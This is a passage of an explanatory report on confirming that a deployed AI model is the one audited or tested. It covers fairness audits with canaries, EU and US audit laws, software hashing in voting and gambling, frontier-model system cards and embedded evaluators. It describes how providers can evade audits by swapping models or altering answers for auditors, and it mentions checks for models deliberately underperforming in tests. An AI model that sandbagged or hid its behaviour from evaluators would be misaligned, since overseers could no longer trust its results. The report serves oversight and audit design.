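|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the gap to 0.05 on 400 known questions | 2 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Lowers the gap to 0.05 on 2,000 candidates | 10 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Removes the gap on 2,000 candidates | 60 | 3% | 46% |

Even the provider in the last row would fail about a quarter of the time if it approved around 60% of applicants, because 400 questions give only a rough measure of a gap. Hiding the questions therefore helps because the provider is uncertain about the sample. A larger candidate set alone would not change the share of answers the provider has to alter.

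Godinot and colleagues give a formula for a number of alterations that is enough to pass with a chosen probability. For a 95% chance in this example, it gives 220 alterations, or 11% of the answers, and 20 canaries would then have a 90% chance of exposing the provider. That figure overstates the protection because fewer alterations may be enough, and the formula would require a gap smaller than zero here. It also required a gap below zero in all seven of their experimental settings, where they assumed that the provider removed the whole gap instead of half of it. This assumption raised the chance of detection with 50 canaries from 20% to 36% for gender in a dataset of credit-card customers, and from 68% to 90% for race in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. For a dataset of online posts in which the smaller group was only 8% of the total, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

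Hiding the questions doesn't help against lender B, which certified h and serves g, because it can answer all 2,000 questions with h, which is fair, without altering any answers. Only the canaries can expose it, because their public answers came from g. If g and h disagree on 5% of applications, 20 well-disguised canaries have a 64% chance of exposing lender B, and 59 have a 95% chance. Disguising the canaries matters less if the lender has committed to h and must prove each audit answer, because recognising a canary doesn't let it prove a false answer. The lender could still treat particular applicants differently from the start if it knew that they would pass their letters to the auditor.

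A similar problem has already arisen outside lending. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so its public advertising library looked cleaner than the service as a whole.

### Audits that use prior knowledge

An auditor with no public answers may still know roughly what good answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who has a dataset with the correct answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A platform that alters its answers to appear fair usually makes them less accurate, so the auditor flags a platform whose error rate on this dataset is higher than an honest model's should be.

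The dataset has to be secret. If the platform knows it, the platform can look for answers that are both fair and accurate enough to avoid suspicion, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that it will always find some under their assumptions. If the dataset is secret, the amount of unfairness the platform can hide depends on how predictable the correct answers are. In an experiment where models had to recognise whether people in photographs were smiling, that amount fell towards zero as the auditor used more examples, up to 5,000. In the other experiments, which included predicting employment from census records, some unfairness remained undetectable even with 5,000 examples.

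Loan repayment is probably closer to the employment task, because good models often predict it wrongly and the auditor has to tolerate many errors. This kind of check would also accept lender B's audit answers, since they come from an accurate and fair model. It can catch a lender that invents answers for the auditor, but it cannot show that the service uses the audited model.

All these comparisons apply only to the period when the tester made them, and a platform can change its model as soon as an audit ends. Anyone can repeat a test against public weights, but new reference answers for a private model require the lender's cooperation, which Godinot and colleagues assume a regulator can compel.

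## What laws and audit schemes require of the deployed system

A regulator needs legal authority to force a lender to supply reference answers or open its records. Four existing regimes cover software whose deployed version affects the public. The EU's AI Act covers credit scoring and other uses it classes as high-risk. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of tools that screen job candidates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises plans for future changes to medical software.

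None of the four requires a cryptographic commitment or remote attestation. Each relies mainly on the company to identify the version it runs.

| | AI Act (credit scoring) | DSA audits | Local Law 144 | FDA change control plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The provider examines its own documentation and quality management | An outside auditor examines the platform's compliance over a stated period | An outside auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | The FDA examines the device and a plan for later changes |
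| Who states which version is in use | The provider, in a signed declaration | The platform, in its answers to the auditor | The employer, on its website | The manufacturer, in its records and labelling |
| Hash or version | Version in the documentation, no hash | Neither | Neither, only a date of first use | Version number, no hash |
| What triggers a new assessment | A substantial modification | The end of the year | The end of the year | A significant change outside the plan |
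| Who checks after deployment | The provider, and the financial supervisor if it chooses to | The next auditor and the European Commission | The city, mostly after complaints | The manufacturer, and the FDA through inspections |

### The AI Act: the lender assesses itself

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex in July, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Credit assessment has the 2027 date, according to the National Law Review. The article on the provider's declaration has formally applied since August 2026, because the delay covers only part of the chapter, but the requirements that the declaration must confirm start in 2027.

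Older systems may be exempt for longer. If the lender puts its scoring system into service in November 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. This gives the lender a reason to describe every later change as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out how the provider of a high-risk system, here the lender, must assess it. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider follows "internal control", checking its own quality management and documentation without any outside body. The AI Act therefore does not require an external assessment of the lender's system, although Godinot and colleagues count the Act among the laws that increasingly mandate such assessments for high-risk systems.

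The lender then signs an EU declaration of conformity. *Article 47* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the lender to identify the system in the declaration, confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements, keep the declaration up to date and hold it for ten years. By signing, the lender accepts responsibility for compliance. The declaration is the Act's nearest equivalent to an owner attestation, but it doesn't have to state the dates when a model ran, what share of decisions it made or how the lender knows either.

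The EU declaration of conformity must give the system's name and type, and any further reference needed to identify and trace it unambiguously (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*). The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page uses nearly the same words for the entry in the EU's database of high-risk systems. A commitment would suit this field well because no two models share one. But a product name and serial number would probably satisfy the requirement too, and both could stay the same while the weights changed. The lender must also keep its database entry current, but the annex does not require a history of earlier entries, so an applicant refused in June might find only the November entry.

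More detail goes into the technical documentation, which the authorities can demand but applicants do not see. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, dated and signed test reports, and relevant changes over the system's life. An inspector could use these records to check the lender's claims, but the lender assigns the version numbers itself, so "version 4.2" on a server and "version 4.2" in a test report may refer to different files. Recording a hash of the file in both places would show whether they are the same.

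Providers of some biometric systems must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, this body may run its own tests, but it can see the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means. Its certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system and, where applicable, the information needed to control it while in use. That last requirement is the Act's most direct link between the assessed system and the running one. A notified body could fulfil it by printing a hash on the certificate and asking for the server's hash at each periodic audit.

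The annex doesn't require it to do so. The right of entry described there covers the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, with no mention of the data centre that serves the answers. AI in regulated products follows the procedures of older product laws instead. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues criticise this arrangement in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, arguing that the resulting risk classes take too little account of AI-specific risks.

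### Changes that require a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, defines this as a change made after the system enters the market or service that the provider did not foresee in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

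This test often disagrees with a hash. The lender might make any of these changes:

- It rounds the weights to save money. The hash changes, but the lender needs a new assessment only if the rounding affects compliance.
- It retrains every month by a procedure described in the original assessment. The hash changes every month, and the lender probably never needs a new assessment.
- It replaces h, the model with the fairness proof, with the more profitable g. Nobody planned this change, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the approval gap, so the lender could argue that g complies just as well as h.
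- It starts using the same model to screen tenants. The hash stays the same, but the lender has changed the purpose and needs a new assessment.

The third case matters most to the applicant. On Lender B's own reading of the requirements, it could swap the models and would only have to record the change. The fairness proof would then no longer apply to the service, though the declaration of conformity might still be correct.

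The wording leaves room for disagreement about which changes count as substantial modifications. Under the definition, a change counts if compliance "is affected". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses a broader test, whether the change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The recital also exempts changes a system makes by continuing to learn, if the provider planned and assessed them at the start. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but a provider under internal control still has to decide whether its own change was substantial.

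### Logs and inspections

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring after launch. Article 12 does not specifically require the log to name the model behind each decision, so a lender could keep a compliant log that doesn't show whether h or g refused a given applicant. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so the log might already have been deleted if an applicant complained after seven, although financial firms must also follow their own sector's record-keeping rules.

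The provider is also responsible for monitoring the system after launch. The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The guidance could recommend comparing the running model's hash with the assessed model's hash every day, which would cost the lender almost nothing.

Inspectors have stronger powers than these paper duties suggest. For a bank or similar lender, the inspector is normally the national financial supervisor. EU market surveillance law lets such authorities make unannounced visits and obtain samples under a cover identity, so the supervisor could submit test applications through the public website, as in the comparisons of audit and public answers.

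The AI Office supervises certain companies, including those that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. Under the amended EU AI Act, it may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and appoint outside experts. It can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. An inspector with these powers could plausibly ask to see a hash of the deployed model computed on the server. Without an earlier commitment to the model, the inspector could compare that hash only with files that the company supplies.

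### Digital Services Act audits

The DSA's auditors examine a service that is already running. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large (generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor has a right of access to relevant data and premises. The audit report states the period it covers and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

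In this respect, a DSA audit resembles the Type 2 reports that accountants write about a company's controls. The audit avoids the gap between a tested copy and a deployed one as long as the auditor studies what users receive. But a platform often runs several ranking models, each on a different group of users, and the auditor depends on the platform to identify them. Article 37 does not require the report to give a version or hash for any of them.

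Such models can also change while someone is studying them. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Under the DSA, a platform must reassess its risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An ordinary update to a ranking model may not meet that threshold, so the auditor might first hear of it a year later.

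The AI Act relies on these audits too. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the amending regulation treats the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the first point of entry for assessing it, though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. If a DSA auditor does not record which model it examined, the AI Office cannot tell from the audit either.

### Local Law 144

An employer in New York City may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor computes an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, but the employer has to publish the figures.

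Auditors normally work from historical data, which record how the tool treated real candidates. Under some conditions, the records can come from other employers who use the same tool. Because the data come from actual use, the audit reflects deployed software, which is an advantage over a laboratory test, but that software may be an earlier version. A vendor could retrain the tool the day after the audit, and the employer could keep citing the old figures until the audit was a year old.

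The employer must also publish the tool's "distribution date", which the city's rules define as the date when the employer began using the tool. That date stays the same through every later update, so it does not show which version is in use.

Two reviews found weak compliance with even the basic duties. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies,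 so the department is also unlikely to notice when a vendor retrains its model.

### The FDA's change control plans

A manufacturer of medical software normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Frequent model updates could therefore require repeated submissions. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid this for planned changes by including a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

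For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner if the new model finds at least as many strokes as the old one on a reserved test set. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer records the result in its quality system and releases the update without a new submission. If it fails, or the manufacturer wants a change outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply.

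The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes before any change takes place. Afterwards it relies on the manufacturer to apply the plan's protocol honestly, though it can check the records during an inspection. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes works similarly, except that a lender using the Act's internal control procedure approves its own plan.

The FDA also does more than the other three regimes to identify versions. Stand-alone medical software has to show a unique device identifier when it starts or in a menu, and for downloaded software the identifier must include the version number. A doctor, unlike the loan applicant, can therefore see a version number. But the manufacturer decides what the software displays, so the number is still only the manufacturer's statement about which version is running.

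### Voting machines, slot machines and cars

Other regulators do compare the approved software with the software in use. The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems, and many states require its certification. A test laboratory compiles the certified software and records the hashes. Election officials can then hash the software on their machines and compare the results with the recorded hashes. The federal guidelines of 2005 recommend that this check be possible without using the software installed on the machine, since an altered program could report the expected hash. An altered program could falsify the lender's start-up logs in the same way.

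Casino inspectors make similar checks on slot machines, and they often call the hash a signature. Many gambling regulators use standards written by a testing company, Gaming Laboratories International. Its standard for slot machines, GLI-11, requires a way to check the program with an outside device, for example through a port or by removing the storage chip.

The company's standard for online gambling, GLI-19, is closer to the lender's case because players use a remote server. The system must use a cryptographic hash to check that its critical programs are authentic copies of the approved ones. It must do this when the operator installs them, at least once every 24 hours, and on demand. There must also be an independent way to verify the programs that does not rely on the system's own security software. So one industry already has a duty to hash the software behind an online service. This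 is not remote attestation, because no hardware signs the result for the player, and the regulator still depends on the operator for access to the right server.

The Volkswagen emissions case showed car regulators the limits of such comparisons. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's diesel cars could recognise a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars turned on their full emission controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a warning that opaque machine-learning systems could deceive auditors in the same way.

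The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a hash check would have passed. Researchers exposed the difference in emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. The EU has since added road tests to the approval of new models. Since September 2020 it has also required each member state to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, with a minimum of five. At least a fifth of these checks must concern emissions.

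Inspectors cannot remove a chip from a cloud service or take the service away, but parts of all three methods still apply. In voting, the idea is that someone other than the vendor should hold the reference hash. The lender's auditor could hold the commitment in the same way. The rule that a machine's own software should not be used to verify itself leads to remote attestation, where the processor replaces the inspector's external device. Unlike a slot machine, which is a single object in a known place, a cloud service may run on hundreds of servers that change every hour. The inspector therefore needs evidence attached to individual answers, or a full server list that the operator cannot edit.

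Road tests carry over as secret purchases and test applications, for which inspectors need ordinary-looking identities and reference answers from the committed model.

### The case for a duty to attest

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the problem in a setting almost identical to the lender's, where a financial institution proves to an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved private model. They call the missing link to the running service the "deployment integrity gap". They suggest closing it with remote attestation, signed transparency logs of the files that servers load, or a chain of hashes that links every input and output to the commitment. In their design, the auditor should have such evidence before issuing a compliance certificate. The laws above require a certificate or a declaration, but not this evidence.

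The main argument for a legal duty to supply attestations is that voluntary evidence will come mostly from honest companies. Lender B gains from serving g and has no reason to volunteer an attestation that would expose it. Most honest lenders will not supply an optional attestation either, so its absence proves little. If every lender had to supply one, a missing or mismatched report would give the supervisor a reason to inspect that lender. Supervisors have few inspectors. Applicants have no means of seeing a substitution, so they can hardly complain about it, and New York's experience suggests that complaints alone will not lead supervisors to the right companies.

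Computing time is a weak objection to verifying every decision made by a small model. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a neural network with about 7,800 parameters on German credit data. On a desktop computer, each proof of inference took 0.74 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. Proving all 97,000 decisions that the lender attributes to its committed model would take about 20 hours at that speed, not counting time added by the surrounding software. Remote attestation would add even less time to each decision. For large language models, only remote attestation is fast enough to cover every answer.

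### The case against

Besides paying for computing time, a small lender would have to move its service to suitable hardware, make its builds reproducible and pay someone to inspect the serving code after each update. A new technical duty for every provider would also reverse the EU's recent policy of reducing compliance work. The 2026 amendments let smaller firms simplify their technical documentation and quality management, and dropped two items from the registration form for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk.

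Frequent updates are a more serious problem. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework, the commitment covers the model's compiled form and calibration settings, so recompiling the model breaks the link, and the earlier proofs don't apply to the new version. If each new hash required a new legal assessment, companies would put off useful changes, including security patches. A law can avoid this by requiring companies to record every change but repeat the assessment only when a change is significant or falls outside an approved plan. An FDA-style plan would suit this arrangement. For each retrained model, the lender would log a new commitment and evidence that the model had passed the agreed test.

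Critics can also point out that attestation would give false assurance. A matching hash shows that the approved software is running, but Volkswagen's approved software contained the defeat device. People might read "attested" as "safe", as they may already do with "certified". This is a reason to require secret tests as well, and to state on every certificate which property the auditor tested. It is a weaker reason to leave out attestation, since a secret test can't identify the model.

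Finally, mandating secure hardware would make regulators dependent on a few chip makers. Godinot and colleagues argue that the need to trust the manufacturer and the physical constraints of deployment limit the use of secure hardware in many regulatory contexts. If researchers broke a widely used processor, every lender that relied on it would lose its evidence at the same time. A law could reduce this risk by accepting any sufficiently strong method, including proofs of inference and supervised reruns of the model.

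These objections apply more strongly to compulsory remote attestation for every high-risk system than to a duty to keep a commitment. Computing a commitment takes almost no processing power. If the commitment appeared in the declaration of conformity and beside each logged decision, a supervisor could later select some decisions and demand proof, a rerun or an attestation for only those. Lender B could still write false entries, but it would have to do so before knowing which ones the supervisor would check. Compulsory attestation is easier to justify where a wrong answer does great harm and users reach the service only through the internet.

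The EU could introduce the commitment without rewriting the AI Act. Article 47 lets the Commission add items to the declaration when technical progress makes them necessary. Such a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. A general duty of remote attestation goes well beyond the contents of a declaration and would probably need new legislation.

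## How evaluations of frontier models identify the model tested

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking other computers on their own or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Outside groups run some of the tests at the companies' invitation, and the companies publish the results in a system card, usually when they release the model. A system card resembles the lender's certificate, but it seldom contains a commitment or any other exact identifier, so readers have to work out from the wording which model the testers used.

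### Why the tested and released versions differ

While a company trains a model, it saves copies of the weights, called snapshots or checkpoints. Outside testers need time to work before release, so they often start on a checkpoint that the company will train further. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. According to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), assessors of its reasoning model o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Further training can add abilities or weaken a model's refusals, so a reassuring result on an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model.

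Testers sometimes deliberately use a version of the model that the public will never get, such as the "helpful-only" version that some developers make without the safeguards. The released model would probably refuse to explain how to make a poison, so testers would learn little about its abilities. The helpful-only version shows what someone might extract after getting round the safeguards, which makes it the cautious choice for measuring abilities, but it can't show how often the released model refuses.

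One name can also cover several models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an evaluation of "GPT-5" without specifying the variant. In reply to a reader's comment, METR's Lucas Sato said the variant was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this.

### How Anthropic's system cards describe the version

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, states that each evaluation used the final snapshot with its safeguards unless otherwise specified. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It ran most of the evaluations itself, but the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model's hacking abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. One exception to the use of the final snapshot alone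 was a test of whether the model could run a propaganda campaign by itself, which also included a helpful-only version. That version fell well short, and the fully trained model refused the tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic promises to name the product tested in each section. But it describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, so a reader cannot tell from the product's name alone which filters were on during a test. Outside evaluators received "different iterations of the model", which may have included versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

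METR, one of those evaluators, had access to the model through an API for ten business days and used three tasks and benchmarks. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The card prints the name Mythos 5.1 in square brackets throughout METR's findings, which suggests that METR's own text used another name. The passage contains no hash, snapshot number or dates of access, so a reader cannot tell whether METR tested the final snapshot or an earlier one.

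The passages in the cards that define the tested versions do not cover whether the results still apply if Anthropic later changes the safeguards. Corrections may appear in a changelog. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and according to a changelog entry of 11 June, an earlier edition had described the "initial version" of one safeguard. Either the safeguard or its description had changed within two days. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models at the time, and uses each new system card to explain whether the new model changes the latest assessment.

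Anthropic also tested the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar, because both are the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable for behaviour that comes from the weights, and matching hashes would let outsiders check that the model is the same. The inference does not cover every answer that Fable 5's users receive. According to CodingFleet, the service passes requests on certain restricted subjects to an older model, Opus 4.8, which affects fewer than 5% of sessions.

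Results pooled from several versions of a model are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a description of a check on whether that model deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and another variant. If each contributed equally, only 250 came from the final snapshot. Testing several checkpoints is more useful when the results are kept separate, because comparing them can reveal whether late training changed the behaviour. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of deception and sabotage that compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints.

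### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

In two well-known cases from April 2025, people found that a published score did not describe the model they could use.

LMArena is a website that shows visitors replies from two unnamed models, asks which they prefer, and ranks the models by the votes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. Users soon questioned the result, and on 8 April LMArena explained that the model it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had partly disclosed this. Its announcement, which Willison also reproduces, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and the model was listed on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

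LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. In these, the variant wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the version that anyone could download. It came 32nd, according to a post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and ranked below several models that had been available for months. LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, and the site changed its policies afterwards.

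LMArena could make this comparison because Meta had released the weights. If Maverick had been available only through Meta's own API, LMArena would have had to trust Meta to supply the released version for the second test. A hash beside the original entry would have shown on the first day that the high-scoring model was not the downloadable one.

The other case is harder to interpret. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions from the research group Epoch AI. Other models solved less than 2%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch tested the released o3 and reported on 18 April 2025 that it had solved about 10%. The discrepancy came to light because Epoch repeated the test after the release.

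Several things had changed at once. OpenAI had submitted a prerelease version in December, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the high score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do more computing on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Epoch had used an updated set of problems and probably a different testing set-up.

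Hashes of the two sets of weights would have answered only part of the question. If the hashes had matched, the gap must have come from the computing budget, the set-up or the problems, and any of these could also have contributed if the hashes had differed. A useful record of a test therefore also has to specify the settings and the exact version of the test. FrontierMath has changed again since then. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across the benchmark's four tiers and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The same weights could score differently on the old and new versions.

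### What outside evaluators can check

Since October 2026, some evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of their terms, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

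| Evaluator | Access | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models and training checkpoints | What employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation before publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its first assessment covers only that run |
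| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks, at least one of them internal-only | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these arrangements is known to include comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash from the servers that answer the public. METR's team at Anthropic is probably best placed to do this. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the team's tools are roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material or details of a model's architecture. A hash does not contain architectural details,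 so METR could publish a match without disclosing any of this protected material.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR judged catastrophic risks from "July 15th models" to be low. People with access to Anthropic's records can identify those models, but the public cannot match the date to a product. Anthropic has no plans to release two of the models in that Risk Report.

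Transluce has to ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so it could request a production hash and report the answer. But if Transluce tests an internal-only model and OpenAI releases a modified version a month later, the ban on publishing those results may keep readers from learning how the two differ. Under Apollo's terms, if an engineer tells Apollo that a tested checkpoint is now in service, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to it formally and, if OpenAI declines, can publish that it did. Such an attestation would be an owner attestation, with the same weaknesses as the lender's statement.

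NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Comparing the tested model with the released one would also miss some dangers that embedded evaluators study. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. To cover that period, evaluators would need a list of every checkpoint that ran with access to the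 company's systems, including each checkpoint's hash and the tests it had passed.

Governments have not solved this problem either. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In October, Lawfare described a separate executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release details of that framework. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials record a hash of the models they test or check it again after release.

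The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could probably use these powers to obtain a hash from a production server, but the Act does not require companies to have one ready.

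The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models comes closer. Its documentation form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. The form's examples are a secure hash if the company distributes the model's files and the web address if it offers the model as a service. A company can change the model without changing the web address, so the evidence is weaker for a service, where users cannot inspect the model.

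### A hash for each deployed snapshot

A stricter proposal would have each company do three things:

1. Publish a hash of every snapshot it deploys, as part of the model's public identifier. The company would also run the model deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output and others can replay a test.
2. Run the system-card tests inside a trusted execution environment, which would sign a complete record of the questions, the answers and the model's hash.
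3. Place an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, meaning with a custodian who releases it only under conditions agreed in advance. The company might set the release for the time when public models are at least as capable on every risk it tracks.

Before the release, the company could use proofs of inference to show that the committed model produced particular answers.

Suppose a company tests a snapshot of a model in May, trains it further, and releases the new snapshot in June. Today, the system card and the service would show the same product name. If the system card also listed the hash of the tested snapshot and the service listed the hash of the released one, readers would know that the results came from a different snapshot. The company could then repeat the tests or explain why the results still apply.

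A dishonest company could label a service 7c1e while running a different model. The escrowed copy makes this riskier for the company, because users could save their prompts and replies from June, and anyone could rerun the prompts and compare the results once the copy became public. The escrow would have to include the hidden system instructions and any random seeds, and the company would have to sign its replies so that it could not dispute them later. This would deter a company that expected to face the consequences, but it would not protect people who used the service in June, since the evidence might arrive years later.

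### Objections to hashes and escrow

Frequent updates are a difficulty, since a company may change its system instructions or filters several times a month. The company could hash each part separately, as the lender does in its log entry, and state which tests it had repeated after each change. Storage would be a small problem. If a company deployed a new snapshot every week and each was as large as the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2, a year's copies would take about 29 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Repeating the tests would take far more work, but the company could publish a hash without repeating them, and readers could then see that it had not.

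A product that routes questions between models needs more than one hash. When Fable 5 hands a question to Opus 4.8, the reply should carry the hash of Opus 4.8. A company might object that this would tell attackers when they had triggered a safeguard and help them find wording that avoids it. It could instead attach an encrypted label that only an auditor can read. Users would then have to rely on the auditor to check that the labels were correct and that each model received its stated share of traffic.

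Companies may also worry about secrecy, since a plain hash would show that two products share weights or that a company had quietly gone back to an older snapshot. Users have good reason to know both. If a company has a legitimate reason to hide these facts, it can include a fresh random number in each commitment it publishes and let an auditor check privately which ones match. A company would also need to list a hash for every numerical format in which it serves the model.

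Security is the strongest objection, and it applies to escrow much more than to hashes. Anyone who stole the escrowed copy could run the model without its safeguards. An extra copy is a real danger for a model such as Mythos 5.1, to which Anthropic limits access because of what it can do in biology and hacking. The company could encrypt the copy and divide the key among five custodians so that at least three would have to cooperate to unlock it. It could also keep the file on its own premises and give the custodian only the hash. The company might then lose or destroy the file, but the custodian's hash would expose any replacement.

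Releasing the copy to the public is riskier still, because nobody can take it back. A company might wrongly judge that public models were already just as dangerous. A government laboratory could instead rerun a sample of saved conversations confidentially, which would provide much of the same evidence.

An evaluator who already works inside the company could check the link without escrow. She would record the checkpoint's hash on test day. On release day she would choose production servers at random, have each compute the hash of the weights it had loaded using a method she had inspected, and publish whether the hashes matched.
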